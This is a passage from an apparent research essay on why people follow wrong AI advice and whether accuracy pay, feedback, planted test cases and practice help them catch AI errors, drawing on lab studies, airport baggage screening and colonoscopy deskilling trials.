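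A test on each participant's first question could detect only a large effect. Three of the seven questions had wrong advice, and people opened the chat on about 60% of them, so only about 55 treated participants and 58 controls would have seen wrong advice on their first question. The difference between their override rates would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The test would probably detect pay's effect if pay caused all of the 22-point effect in Study 3, but would usually miss it if pay caused half.

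Shaw and Nave placed the question without the chat at random in the sequence, which can also help separate the effect of feedback from that of pay. About 30 treated people answered it in each position, and those who answered it first had not yet received any feedback. If feedback taught people to look for traps, the treated group's accuracy on this question should rise more than the control group's as the question comes later in the sequence. The treated group should already be more accurate when the question comes first if the effect is mostly due to pay.

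A new experiment could give one group feedback on practice puzzles before they see the assistant. They would learn about the traps and their own weaknesses, but nothing about the assistant. Another group could see a record of the assistant's right and wrong answers without attempting any puzzles.

### Belief in the assistant or surrender?

Shaw and Nave's reason for including feedback implies different predictions depending on why people follow the assistant. If people defer to it because they think it is accurate, they should stop once they think they would do better alone. If they surrender, they adopt its answers without comparing its accuracy with their own, so they should keep following it even after they come to think poorly of it.

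In Study 3, users followed the assistant less often but still commonly did so, which fits both accounts. A user who still thought the assistant was 75% accurate had good reason to follow it, so loss of trust probably explains few of the extra overrides.

The first experiment by Jones and colleagues is a harder test of the belief account. After feedback on four straight errors, students rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and how often it was wrong at 5.6 out of 7. When a question has two options, anyone who thinks an adviser is usually wrong should choose the one it didn't recommend. Yet 61% adopted the assistant's answer on the last question. Some switching was likely anyway because the students were so unsure, but 61% was significantly above the chance level, which Jones and colleagues put at about 40% (p = .007).

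This looks like surrender, but the students may also have found the argument convincing, since people can distrust a source and still be persuaded by what they read. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line statement of the assistant's answer, with no conversation. After feedback on a bad record, 6% of them followed the wrong answer, compared with 21% of those who had a conversation. Neither figure was reliably above chance, but across the whole experiment conversations were much more persuasive than bare answers (42% against 17%). Shaw and Nave's assistant also gave a short explanation with each answer, so some people who followed it may have believed the explanation.

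Separating these possibilities would take more than six questions. Researchers would need to continue until most people thought the assistant was less accurate than they were, asking them along the way how the two compared. They could then show some people the assistant's answers with explanations and others the answers alone. If people shown only the answers still copied them, even though they thought the assistant was less accurate and could check the puzzles themselves in seconds, neither its perceived accuracy nor its arguments could explain the copying.

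## What changes when AI advice is used at work

In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, half the assistant's advice was wrong, most people could check it in seconds, and the treated group found out at once whether each answer was right. At work, wrong advice is usually rarer and harder to check, and the right answer may arrive months later or not at all. But professionals often have more than 20 cents at stake on an answer, which should make them more careful.

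### Most of the advice is right

A check was worth 4 cents if the assistant was wrong half the time, a right answer paid 20 cents, and the user caught 40% of errors. If the assistant is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.16 cents. If the user values the effort of checking at 2 cents, a right answer would have to pay $2.50 to make checking worthwhile.

Careless checks also do more damage when nearly all the advice is right, because there is more right advice to reject by mistake. The treated group in Study 3 rejected about 8% of right advice. The table shows the value of a check, before counting the effort, if checking always leads people to reject right advice at that rate.

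| Share of advice that is wrong | Gain from catching errors | Loss from rejecting right answers | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 cents | 0.80 cents | 3.20 cents |
| 10% | 0.80 cents | 1.44 cents | −0.64 cents |
| 2% | 0.16 cents | 1.57 cents | −1.41 cents |

At a 2% error rate, this user would do better never to check, even if checking took no effort. The 8% is probably too high for such a reliable assistant, since people would presumably hesitate to reject its answers. But checking would help only if it spoiled fewer than about 1 in 120 right answers.

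A bigger reward makes a careful check worth the effort, but it doesn't make a careless one worthwhile, because it raises the loss from spoiling a right answer in the same proportion as the gain from fixing a wrong one. Suppose a wrong figure in a contract would cost a company $1,000, and an employee catches 40% of errors without spoiling any right answers. At a 2% error rate, each check saves the company $8 on average. If the employee's time costs $60 an hour, it is worth spending up to eight minutes on each check.

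People would also learn less about the assistant's mistakes from feedback. Someone who saw six answers, the same number as in Study 3, would have only an 11% chance of seeing at least one error.

### Rare errors are harder to notice

The checking formula treats the chance of catching an error as fixed, but people seem to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. *Near-Perfect Automation* tested an extreme case, in which 73 people spent 40 minutes monitoring three automated search feeds that made just two errors, a missed target and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the missed target, while 67% caught the false alarm.

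A person can inspect whatever a false alarm flags, but an omission gives no clue where to look. Chatbot users may likewise find it harder to notice what a summary leaves out than a false statement in it. However, everyone in the experiment monitored equally reliable feeds, so the result doesn't show how many failures they would have caught if failures had been common.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) develops a questionnaire on how prone people are to inattention when using automation. It also reviews an earlier experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. The review finds complacency among both experts and novices.

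Even when they search without automation, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when experimenters cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%. For someone checking an AI's work, a wrong answer is a rare target. Judging an argument differs from scanning an image, but if rarity cut the user's catch rate from 40% to 20%, a check at the 2% error rate would be worth only 0.08 cents.

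Money can offset some of the difficulty of spotting rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity affected performance more. An employer could try paying more for catching a wrong answer than for accepting a right one, but people would then have a reason to reject right answers too, unless they were penalised for mistaken rejections.

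### Errors that people cannot check

Current chatbots seldom fail on questions as easy to check as the bat-and-ball problem, and the mistakes they still make are likely to be harder for users to spot. For example, Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models often answered the other questions correctly, but all three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user who hasn't seen the film can't quickly check that answer. Six film questions are weak evidence about AI errors in general, however.

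*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that researchers had passed to people because an AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was wrong on 76 (62%), a higher error rate than in Study 3, yet people who saw its output adopted wrong answers more often than not. A form of help called Top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy well above the unaided level when the AI was right but did not meaningfully improve it when the AI was wrong.

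An average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to when checking is worthwhile. Suppose an assistant is wrong 2% of the time overall, and half of its errors fall among the 5% of answers it marks as doubtful. It is then wrong on 20% of the doubtful answers. If the user still catches 40% of errors, checking a doubtful answer is worth 1.6 cents, ten times the average. But these are likely to be the hardest questions, and marking an answer as doubtful doesn't give the user the knowledge to judge it. If the user catches only 10% of the errors, the value falls to 0.4 cents.

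Experts also have trouble catching AI errors when a task has no simple test of correctness. *EduPanel* (2026) planted some wrong ratings in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, then asked experts to verify the output. The experts detected 29% of the 2-point errors, 41% of the 3-point errors and 55% of the 4-point errors, which were the largest.

These experts had rated the videos before seeing the AI's ratings, and they revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The researchers conclude that experts often recognize a bad AI rating without changing their own. But an expert whose own rating was sound should keep it when the AI's is wrong, so the low revision rate on the planted errors is partly good news. The low rate where the AI was right is less welcome, because rating first may have protected the experts from wrong advice mainly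 by making them less willing to take any advice.

### When the right answer arrives

Neither remedy can work until someone knows the right answer, because workers can't be told whether they were correct, or paid for being correct, before then. How long that takes varies greatly between kinds of work.

| When the truth arrives | Example | What the worker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Code that fails an automated test | The code is wrong, although code that passes may have faults the tests don't cover |
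| Weeks or months later | A diagnosis that the course of the illness confirms or contradicts | Whether the diagnosis was right, if anyone reports back |
| Never, for many decisions | A hiring decision | How the new employee performs, but not how the rejected applicants would have done |

Programmers work in conditions closest to those of Study 3, with the added advantage that they can run tests before accepting the AI's code. Checking may therefore take almost no effort, and it doesn't depend on their own judgment. Accuracy pay and extra feedback are then of little help, except with faults that the tests miss.

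If a doctor used AI advice for ten patients a day and learned how each case turned out three months later, they would make roughly 600 decisions before hearing about the first. By then they might not remember why they had followed the advice. This delay weakens accuracy pay less than feedback, because people can work harder today for a bonus they expect next quarter but can't learn from a result that doesn't exist yet.

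In hiring, incomplete feedback also favors the AI. A recruiter who overrides a recommendation to reject someone may later watch that person fail in the job, but one who follows a wrong recommendation to reject a good applicant never sees the mistake. Even a recruiter who learned from every available outcome could therefore overestimate how safe it is to follow the AI.

### What professionals have at stake

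A bonus for accuracy may still be useful at work, even though professionals can lose clients or their jobs over a serious mistake, because the person who makes the effort to check often bears little of the loss from an error. If a recruiter follows bad advice, the employer pays the new hire's salary. Under the acceptance rule, the recruiter's decision depends only on what the recruiter would personally lose from the mistake.

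In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to exert effort as the AI gets better, so a good AI can produce worse combined results than a mediocre one. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations. According to an account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge applicants' math ability. The applications came from an international test of adult skills, which provided the correct answers that recruiters normally lack.

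According to a Big Think account of the experiment, recruiters with a higher-quality AI did worse than those with a lower-quality one. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly.

A better AI leads to worse decisions only if people become much less attentive. In an invented example where the recruiter never changes a right answer to a wrong one, an AI that is right 75% of the time and a recruiter who catches 60% of its errors get 90% right together. If a better AI is right 85% of the time but the recruiter catches only 20% of its errors, they get 88% right. An AI that was right 98% of the time would beat both pairs even if nobody checked its advice. The danger is therefore greatest with an AI that is good enough that people stop checking it carefully but still makes many mistakes, unless the few errors of a better one are very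 harmful.

Professional experience evidently didn't keep these recruiters alert. But Dell'Acqua had hired them for the experiment, and they would never work with the applicants they picked. Recruiters whose managers reviewed their choices might have tried harder.

Accuracy pay would give workers a larger personal stake in making accurate decisions, but it has known weaknesses as a management tool. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance pay raised quality only on tasks where extra effort helps. They also cite work on how employees rewarded for one part of a job may neglect the others. For instance, a benefits officer who earns a bonus for accurate decisions might check the AI's advice more carefully but spend less time explaining the result to applicants.

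### Planted threats in airport baggage

When workers find out late or never whether they were right, an employer can create cases with a known answer and slip them into ordinary work. Airports have done this for years with screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of hand luggage. Real guns and bombs almost never turn up in the luggage, so screeners have few chances to learn whether they would notice one.

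Airports use a system called threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that TIP makes threats seem more common and gives screeners frequent feedback that they would otherwise lack. TIP also measures each screener's hit rate, the percentage of planted threats they detect. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

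The United States has a similar arrangement. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses planted threats to keep screeners attentive and to monitor them. Managers review the results every month and send anyone who scores below a secret target for more training.

Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and earlier research had found rates of about 80% to 90%. These figures show that screeners catch most planted threats, but not that planting them improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the airports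 that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily check because TIP performance data are secret. Even the TSA had incomplete data in 2016, when GAO recommended that it require airports to submit full results and that it analyze them nationally.

A good score on planted threats doesn't guarantee good detection of real ones. GAO later noted that undercover tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general in 2017 found deficiencies in screeners' performance. The government classified the results of such tests, but International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* relayed an ABC News source's claim that the failure rate was about 80%. The source was anonymous, and the figure isn't directly comparable with the 88% hit rate in Europe because undercover tests also probe equipment and procedures. Still, it suggests that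 an organization should not treat planted cases as its only measure of safety.

A gap could arise because screeners can recognize some of the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 planted images, and 34% of the images showed a visible artifact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws appeared in 65% of the images where the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but in 8% of those where it had added the threat to a bag. Screeners who learn to look for bad fakes could raise their scores without getting better at finding weapons.

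### Why planted cases work

Planted cases make a rare event seem more common and also give people feedback. Becker and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a letter-search task. Participants looked for rare targets, a T or an O, among similar letters. The researchers inserted extra targets in one block of trials, and they measured how many of the ordinary targets participants found.

In their fourth experiment, with 81 people, inserting the extra targets raised detection of the ordinary ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain came from the letter that made up 80% of the extra targets, for which detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance.

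About half the participants got feedback on the planted cases, and the benefit of planting did not differ significantly between them and the rest (p = .38). People with feedback found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%). But those averages include the block without planted targets, in which nobody got feedback, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted cases work mainly by making targets seem more common, though they still recommend feedback because it ensures people see the targets they missed.

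This makes it harder to improve people's ability to catch AI errors in general. Planting wrong sums in an assistant's answers might make accountants check its sums without making them any more likely to notice that it had cited a regulation that doesn't exist. An employer would have to plant the kinds of error the assistant really makes and update them as the assistant changed.

Planting wrong advice may also make workers more suspicious without making them much better at telling wrong advice from right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes an earlier series of seven attempts to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their task used Ts and Ls, which are easy to tell apart once someone looks straight at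 them. Wrong advice at work is often much harder to distinguish from right advice.

A field experiment on a medical labeling platform found the same trade-off. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed contests in which 290 people classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. One image in three had a known answer. People received feedback on those images, and their accuracy on them determined who won prizes of up to $30. The researchers randomly assigned people to contests in which either 20% or 50% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells. Among the other images, the share was always 20%.

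When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the normal ones. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer cancerous cells and flagged more normal ones. Because normal cells outnumbered cancerous ones four to one, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate added four times as many errors as a one-point drop in the miss rate removed. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when a miss could be fatal, but it isn't the same as overriding the AI only when its advice is wrong.

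The same effect may partly explain the lab result. An assistant that is wrong half the time is like feedback on a series of images in which half show cancer, and it could make people more willing to reject advice than they would be at work.

### What it would take with AI advice

Planted errors in AI advice would be a bigger burden for an employer than the pictures of guns are for an airport. If an assistant gives two wrong answers in every 100, the employer would have to add nine more for every 100 ordinary answers to raise the apparent error rate to about 10%. Workers would spend time on those nine answers for no other benefit, and the software would have to block any they accepted before a customer or patient acted on them. On Epping and colleagues' labeling platform, a third of the images produced no new labels.

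Adding a second reviewer might be a better use of time than planting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve the share of cancers detected over double screening, in which two people read the same images. This does not show whether planted cases would help a reviewer who works alone. For AI advice, the closest equivalent to double screening would be a colleague who works out an answer without seeing the assistant's.

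It is unclear whether anyone has run a field experiment that randomly assigns accuracy pay or immediate feedback to people who use AI advice in their ordinary jobs. Epping and colleagues randomized the mix of feedback, but their participants had no AI advice. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice, but he hired them for the experiment. Shaw and Nave call for experiments outside the laboratory, for example in financial apps, online health platforms and retail recommendation systems.

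Planted errors would make such a trial much easier because they supply the known answers that both remedies need. A company could randomly assign workers to four groups, giving one a bonus for catching planted errors, another immediate feedback, a third both and the last neither. Detecting a difference between override rates of 40% and 50% in any two groups would take about 390 wrong answers per group, and more if each worker judged several of them. At a natural error rate of 2%, the company would need more than 19,000 answers per group to collect that many, and someone would have to find the errors. Adding nine planted errors for every 100 ordinary answers would reduce the total to fewer than 5,000 per group. The company would also have to count how often people rejected right advice.

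## Whether the gains last over time

The gains from accuracy pay and immediate feedback could last in three senses. People might keep checking the AI's advice for as long as the pay and feedback continue, keep checking after both have stopped, or carry the habit over to another task or another AI tool. A remedy could succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others. For example, a worker paid for catching planted errors might check carefully for years but stop when the bonus ends.

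Study 3 can't show whether the gains last, because it was a single session with one assistant and one kind of puzzle, and nobody's pay or feedback stopped partway through. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions also test a remedy within a single session and measure its effects immediately, so they can't show whether those effects persist.

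### Fact-checkers who improved with practice

Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking task in several rounds, drawing raters from the same pool. They don't say when the rounds took place. By the final round, the raters had practiced on earlier versions of the task and on similar work for other teams. That round had four groups, averaging 471 people, and each person rated about 28 sentences. One group worked unaided, and each of the other three used a different version of the assistant.

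Across all 1,918 sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was right about 60% of the time.

| What raters saw | Earlier round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3%, better than unaided | No reliable difference from unaided |
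| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score | No reliable difference from unaided | 70.0%, worse than unaided |

The evidence seems to have stopped helping mainly because unaided raters caught up. They gained about 7 points between the two rounds, while the published estimates imply that raters who saw the evidence gained at most about 3.

As raters improve, they can also lose more accuracy to a persuasive assistant, even if they rely on it no more than before. Suppose people replace 30% of their own judgments, chosen at random, with those of an AI that is right 60.5% of the time. Someone who is right 67.3% of the time alone loses about 2 percentage points, and someone who is right 74.1% of the time loses about 4. People who improve with practice would therefore have to rely on the assistant less, or more selectively, to keep the loss from growing. However, only the version that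 showed everything did significant harm. The same output without the confidence score made no reliable difference.

Jain and colleagues did not follow individual raters from round to round, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. They also do not report the final round separately for right and wrong verdicts, a breakdown that would show whether practice made people better at rejecting the wrong ones. They tested their accuracy bonus only in an earlier round, so the final round can't show whether the effects of accuracy pay last. It does show that people can get much better at a task without such a bonus, so a long workplace trial would need a control group.

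### When pay or feedback stops

A brief search found no experiment that gave people accuracy pay or feedback, withdrew it and then measured how often they overrode wrong AI advice, though one may exist. Jones and colleagues told their feedback groups the right answer after every conversation and never withdrew this feedback.

The closest test is the rearrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which early feedback still reduced agreement with the algorithm after the feedback stopped. But this was within a single session in which everyone was paid for accuracy, and the effect could have been general distrust of the algorithm.

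*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) covers a longer period, but it examines the withdrawal of the AI rather than of pay or feedback. Over four weeks, participants judged whether information was true or false before, during and after getting help from an AI. Their accuracy on new items after the help ended fell steadily from week to week (p < .001), and more steeply than their accuracy before the help. The study did not test whether people reject wrong advice, but the result is a reason not to assume that people have absorbed a skill because they perform well with support.

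### Why people might stop checking

Checking could fade simply because the assistant is usually right. Take the earlier example of a user whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy fell from 90% to 12/16, or 75%, over the six answers in Study 3. If they go back to an everyday assistant that is right 98% of the time, and count its answers in the same way, their estimate after n more answers is:

(12 + 0.98n) / (16 + n)

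This reaches 90% again after 30 answers, which a regular user might see within a few days. The user would be right to trust the everyday assistant more, but they would have less reason to check its answers by the time it made a serious mistake.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI over time, although they recognized its imperfections. But trust doesn't always grow with use. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received AI advice on every question engaged with it less and less. When the AI sometimes withheld its advice, their acceptance rate stayed closer to its original level.

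This decline was not an improvement in selective override, because the analysis covered questions where the expert's first answer was wrong and the advice would have helped. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the estimated benefit of withholding advice on the last two questions was less than twice its standard error, and non-experts showed no such benefit. Jones and colleagues give another reason to doubt that trust must build up slowly. Their students relied heavily on the assistant from the start and cut back only when they had evidence of errors, so many users may have little trust left to gain.

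Ending a bonus would weaken the reason to check, even for someone who remembered every mistake. In an earlier example, a check was worth 5 cents to a user who could earn a 20-cent bonus and knew the assistant was wrong half the time. Without the bonus, a check is worth 1 cent, so the user should stop checking if the effort still equals 2 cents.

Pay might even leave people less willing to check advice after it ends than they were before it began. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, in which people rewarded for something they already liked doing may do less of it once the reward ends. Control participants in Study 3 rejected some wrong advice without a bonus, so some motivation existed without pay. It is unknown whether a 20-cent bonus would weaken that motivation. To find out, a trial would have to compare people whose bonus had ended with people who had never had one.

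### Why checking might last

Checking could also become easier. Someone who has learned to add the two prices in the bat-and-ball problem can quickly do it again. If practice cut the effort of a check from the equivalent of 2 cents to half a cent, the user in the example would keep checking after the bonus ended, because a check would still be worth 1 cent to them. A habit would be stronger still, since people would check without first considering whether it was worthwhile. None of the experiments on AI advice described so far shows that answering a few paid questions, or even a few hundred, creates such a habit.

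A corrected belief about the assistant may last longer than the motivation to check its advice, especially in people who stop using it. Someone who gives up on an assistant after several bad answers no longer sees its good ones, so they have no reason to change their mind. Their low opinion could last long after the developer has fixed the problem, and this lasting effect is not useful if the new version would have helped them.

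*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that when researchers lowered the quality of an AI's advice, the performance of people who kept using it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. This suggests that people's suspicion of AI advice need not last if they can quickly become suspicious again when the advice gets worse. But the mistakes they make before they adjust may be serious, and at work they may get no feedback showing that the AI has changed.

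### Carrying the habit to another tool

Whether checking carries over depends on what people learned. Someone who has learned that one assistant fails at trick puzzles has little reason to check a different assistant's summary of a contract, but someone who has learned to distrust their own first impression might do better with both the puzzles and the summary. In the letter-search experiment by Becker and colleagues, detection improved mostly for the letter they planted most often, which suggests that the benefit of planted cases can be quite narrow.

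General suspicion would carry over more easily, but it could do harm when the tool is good. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* includes an art task in which non-experts' accuracy fell from a baseline of 51.2% to 34.0% on five questions with misleading advice. The people who held up best on those questions tended to do worse on the 19 questions where the AI was right (a correlation of −.42), presumably because some of them resisted all the advice. In a dermatology task with professionals, misleading advice lowered accuracy less, from 51.0% to 43.9%, and the link between resisting bad advice and missing good advice was weaker. The two tasks differed in too many ways to attribute these differences to expertise.

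A test of whether the gains carry over to a new tool would have to include both right and wrong advice from that tool. Otherwise, if workers who had earned a bonus for checking one assistant rejected more of the next one's advice, right and wrong alike, an employer might mistake the higher override rate for success.

### Overriding takes skill

People can reject wrong advice without knowing the right answer, but they need to know the right answer to correct it. In Study 3, participants who had accuracy pay and feedback gave the right answer in most cases where they overrode the assistant. A user who had lost the ability to solve the puzzles might still suspect that the assistant was wrong, but would often replace its answer with another wrong one.

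A loss of skill also weakens the reason to check. A check was worth 4 cents to the user who caught 40% of errors. If that user came to catch only 20%, it would be worth 2 cents, which is no more than the effort it takes. The acceptance rule also implies that people who are less accurate alone should accept advice from a less accurate AI. They would then do less of the work themselves, and their skill could decline further.

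Most adults won't forget how to add two prices, but people are more likely to lose skills they keep up through daily practice, such as spotting a small growth on a video screen. Doctors still need that skill because they have to find the growth without help when an AI misses it.

### Endoscopists after the arrival of AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centers. Each had done more than 2,000 examinations. The centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

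The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60.

This is worrying, but it isn't strong evidence that AI caused a loss of skill, because the study randomized only which days used AI, not the comparison between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

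On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without AI and that the AI made up part of the loss. But a change in the patients could also have lowered detection on both kinds of day, and these results don't show which explanation is right. The difference between AI and non-AI days in the later period was about 3 points, less than the margin of error of about 4.5.

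In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori said they had designed it to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

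A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
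|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' improvement did not persist after the AI was removed, although Pedersen and colleagues had predicted that it would. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted results are misleading. They appear to show that the doctors kept more than half of their gain, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal, and two of those three had been among the group's lowest scorers from the start.

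The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their odds ratio after the AI was removed was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss close to the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it enough to lose much.

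van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, distinguish deferring to a wrong suggestion from gradually losing practice at a task the AI has taken over. They recommend that hospitals schedule regular work or simulations with the AI switched off, and measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. Practice without AI could preserve the skill that overriding needs, but it wouldn't show whether doctors use that skill when a wrong suggestion is on the screen. To find that out, a hospital would also have to test them on cases where the AI's advice is known to be wrong.
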